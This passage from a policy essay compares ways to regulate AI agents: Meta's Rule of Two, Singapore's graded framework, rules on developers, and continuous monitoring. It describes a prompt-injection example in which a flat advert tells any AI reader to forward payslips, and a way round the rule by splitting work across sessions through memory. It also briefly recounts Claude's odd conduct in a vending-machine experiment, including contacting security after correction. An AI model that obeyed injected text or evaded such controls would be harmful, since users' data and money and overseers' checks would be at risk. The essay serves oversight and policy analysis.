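Some of the danger comes from combining properties that are each fairly harmless. The main example is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. An advertisement for a flat might include a line instructing any AI that reads it to forward its user's payslips to a certain address. Models can't reliably distinguish such instructions from their user's own, and Meta regards this as an unsolved weakness of all large language models.

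Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore limits what an agent may combine. Until researchers can reliably detect such attacks, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must have a person's approval or some other reliable check. Each property is either present or absent, so there are eight possible configurations.

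| Untrusted input | Private data | Outside action | A version of the assistant | Unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Answers questions from a fixed guide to renting | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Summarises advertisements | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Sorts the nurse's own documents | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Sends a standard enquiry to one trusted agency | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Compares advertisements with her payslips | Yes |
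| Yes | No | Yes | Writes to any landlord, without seeing her files | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Pays rent to a landlord whose details she entered | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Reads advertisements, uses her bank details and pays deposits | No |

The rule flags one configuration in eight, the one with all three properties. A law that tested each property separately could not isolate that case. If no single property triggered a duty, the law would flag none of the eight. If any property did, it would flag seven, including the program that only summarises advertisements. If external action alone did, it would flag four, only one of which has all three properties.

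In a real product, the Rule of Two reduces the need for supervision less than one in eight suggests. An assistant might have ten optional tools, of which three bring in untrusted text, two reach private data, two act outside and three do none of these. Users can combine the tools in 1,024 ways, and (2^3 − 1) × (2^2 − 1) × (2^2 − 1) × 2^3 = 504 of these have all three properties. A law triggered by any one property would cover 1,016. The Rule of Two therefore halves the number of configurations that need supervision, which is useful, but the remaining half are probably the ones people most want.

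Google's Chrome team had an earlier, similar rule for browser code that handles untrusted input. The Spanish data protection agency, AEPD, drew on the version for agents when it advised against combining the three properties without human oversight. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that automatically answers email from anyone and has unrestricted access to sensitive information.

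AEPD considers the rule only a minimum starting point for data protection. An agent that satisfies it may still rely on outdated information about a person or collect more data than it needs. AEPD also does not consider a formal impact assessment necessary for every agent, since the need depends on the processing the agent is part of.

Meta's hypothetical examples include a travel assistant that searches the web and holds its user's private information. To satisfy the rule, the developer requires a person to confirm any action "like making a reservation or paying a deposit". Of the approaches so far, this comes closest to what the nurse needs. But the duty to ask depends on what else the assistant can read and reach, so it may disappear if the developer cuts off the untrusted input. An assistant that paid only landlords on an approved list could pay without asking, even if it got the amount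 wrong. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address ordinary mistakes, or users who click "confirm" without reading.

In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), the programmer Simon Willison praised the rule because it covers more than his own earlier test, the "lethal trifecta", which dealt only with data theft. He later objected that the rule accepts an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things, as long as it has no private data, even though that combination can still do harm. For example, an assistant in the sixth row of the table could be tricked into sending abusive letters to a hundred landlords. A defender of the rule could read "sensitive systems" broadly enough to include a payment service or a mailbox, which would catch the worst cases but make the rule vaguer.

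Splitting the work between sessions is the obvious way around this trigger. One session reads the advertisements and saves a summary to memory, and the next opens the nurse's bank details and pays. If the developer treats its own memory as trusted, neither session has all three properties, but the summary may still contain the hidden instruction. To close this gap, a regulator would have to require developers to trace untrusted text through every memory and agent it passes through. Security specialists call this taint tracing, and for an agent with many connections it takes much more work than checking for the three properties.

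### Singapore's graded framework

Singapore's government published advice on grading agents in January 2026. The responsible ministry, MDDI, calls it the first of its kind in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the media and telecommunications regulator, wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The advice, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), reached version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

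An organisation estimates how serious a failure would be and how likely it is. Severity depends on the field of use, the agent's access to sensitive data and external systems, the range of its actions and whether they are reversible. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to outside systems and reliance on another company's agent. IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", meaning what its tools allow it to do, from its autonomy, so this approach can handle the calculator agent.

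The framework also recommends points at which a person should approve an action. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, along with permanent deletion and sending messages. It suggests that users could also set limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. The nurse could let the assistant pay for a €20 credit check without asking but have it stop before paying a deposit. China's policy on agents, by contrast, leaves open which decisions need the user's authorisation.

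When Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, replaced its own system for IT requests with an agent, it first graded each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic.

| Tier | Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Resetting a password | Act once the person asking confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
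| 2 | 30% | Repairing a faulty data connection | Diagnose and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Changing security settings | Nothing |

Out of 1,000 requests, engineers would approve 300 and handle 100 themselves. They would see the other 600 only through the audits. The nurse's deposit would probably belong in tier 2, because a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, but she can check the landlord's name and account in a minute.

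The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts agents into five levels instead of three. Agents at the lowest level get a quick review, and those at the highest need a technical system that enforces policy while they run. MSD also confines agents built into other companies' software to that software by default, because they may not have been tested across several systems.

An obvious objection is that companies assess themselves. Dayos and MSD drew their tiers in different places, and a careless company could put everything in its lowest tier without breaking any rule. In the framework's defense, advice can change quickly. IMDA revised its framework four months after publishing it, adding newer risks such as those of complex systems, while the EU needed a new regulation to postpone some dates. A court might also use the framework as a benchmark when deciding whether a company had been careless.

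Approval can become a formality, as it might for the recruiter with 190 rejections to approve in one morning. IMDA warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right. Since May it has recommended that organisations track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A clerk who approves 200 payments in ten minutes, for example, spends an average of three seconds on each. The same records would show whether a company was claiming a low level of autonomy for its agent based on approvals that reviewers gave routinely.

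### Rules on the company

Lawmakers could also regulate the agent's developer rather than the agent. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would apply the main duties to the largest AI developers as companies, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development. They focus on the most advanced AI, where a company's conduct can matter as much as the properties of a particular model. That conduct includes how well the company guards its models and how it uses them internally before release.

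This trigger would be easy to apply, because accountants can establish a company's spending and nobody has to decide whether an agent is a companion or a search engine. An agent wouldn't need to be reclassified when it gained new tools, since the duties would cover whatever the company makes. They would also cover the internal model in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, however much computation went into training it.

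The flat-hunting company would fall far below any such threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan intend to exempt small firms, and would reply that ordinary law can deal with ordinary harms. This approach is reasonable for catastrophic risks, which at present come mostly from a handful of developers. It does not help with the deposit, and the case for it weakens if small companies can build dangerous agents from cheap downloadable models.

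A large developer might try to evade the rule by splitting into subsidiaries, but a law can count affiliated companies together, as California's SB 53 does for revenue. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already base duties partly on the company, since their fullest duties depend on revenue as well as compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base duties much less on the model.

### Continuous monitoring

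Most of these approaches still depend on a judgement someone makes before the agent acts. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that periodic oversight doesn't give regulators suitable tools to supervise agents and intervene when necessary. In Anthropic's vending machine experiment, Claude offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and tried to contact the company's security staff after being corrected. An assessor would probably not have predicted this behaviour, but someone reading the logs would have noticed it.

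Under continuous monitoring, an agent's behaviour triggers duties. The provider or the regulator watches for certain events, such as a payment to a new kind of recipient, and a duty to investigate, pause or report begins when one occurs. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but Gardhouse and colleagues think agents need more than this. Regulators would still need to classify agents to decide which of many thousands to watch.

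Rare harms also take a long time to show up in monitoring data. If an update raises the share of the assistant's deposits that go to swindlers from 0.2% to 1%, a company that handles 1,000 deposits a month would expect ten such deposits instead of two, and would probably notice. A company that handles 50 would have a 0.99^50 ≈ 61% chance of seeing none that month. In both cases some users lose money before anyone detects the change, so monitoring can't replace a confirmation step.

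Another difficulty is that each provider sees only its own part of what happens. The AI Act requires providers to analyse how their systems interact with others, but Nugteren notes that the Act has no mechanism for sharing the findings. In one experiment cited in the Mila brief, researchers combined two models that were safe by themselves, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. Together, the models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when used separately.

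Complete logs may not show who was responsible either. In another study that Nugteren cites, AI systems identified the agent that had caused a failure 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failure logs and remained unsure about 15–30% of cases. Both studies used older models, so the figures may have improved. Nugteren recommends identifiers that show which agents took part in an interaction, and logs detailed enough to reconstruct it. China's 2026 standard on identity codes could supply similar identifiers.

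The cost may be the strongest argument against monitoring. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves conclude that governing agents well requires technical expertise and expensive institutions that governments currently struggle to provide. To reduce the cost, monitoring could start with a few kinds of action, such as payments, deletions and messages to strangers, which would also keep the regulator out of most private conversations. The regulator would need something like Nannini and colleagues' inventory to decide which actions to monitor.

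### Comparing the six

The table rates each approach as if a legislature had made it binding. The ratings are judgements based on how each approach works, not measurements, and those for costs to small firms are the least certain.

| Approach | Certainty before release | Changes after release | Cost to small firms | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of actions | High for a fixed set of tools, low with a browser | Covered if the company updates the list | Moderate, mostly legal advice | Moderate: leave entries vague |
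| Levels or profiles of autonomy | Fairly high for levels, lower for profiles | Covered only if the level follows the user's settings | Low, unless certificates are compulsory | High: add a button that nobody reads |
| Combination rule | High | Covered as soon as a new tool adds a property | Low for simple agents | Moderate: split the work between sessions |
| Singapore's grading | Moderate, since companies judge for themselves | Covered by repeated assessment | Flexible | High without outside checks |
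| Rules on the company | Very high | Covered for large companies only | None below the line | Low for the largest companies |
| Continuous monitoring | Low | The best coverage | High | Low if the regulator can see the logs |

A rule on the company is the most certain because it does not depend on the agent, but for the same reason it leaves out most agents. Monitoring covers more agents but is less certain. The combination rule does well in both of the first two columns because it addresses only one family of attacks, and a developer can apply it before release and again whenever someone adds a tool. It is probably the cheapest starting point for a small firm, which would still need a separate rule for payments that go wrong without an attacker.

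None of the six is yet a general legal duty written for agents. Singapore's framework is official and companies are using it, but it has no penalties. AEPD's guidance is also official, but PPC Land describes it as a technical and legal framework, not an enforcement ruling. The GDPR behind it is binding and carries fines. The guidance leaves out home use of agents, so it offers little help on the nurse's own use of her assistant. Data protection authorities in France and Britain have also published on agents, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

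The law covers only part of what the other proposals call for. Most of the EU laws that Nannini and colleagues' inventory points to are in force, but the inventory itself is advice. IMDA has adapted Feng and colleagues' levels, and TrustX has adopted them, but nobody appears to issue autonomy certificates. The agentic profiles and the Risk Jump remain academic proposals. California's company-size test is in force and New York's takes effect in January 2027, but neither state has adopted Ball and Ramakrishnan's broader version. The AI Act's monitoring duties for systems listed in Annex III begin in December 2027, but the closer supervision by regulators that Gardhouse and colleagues want has no start date.
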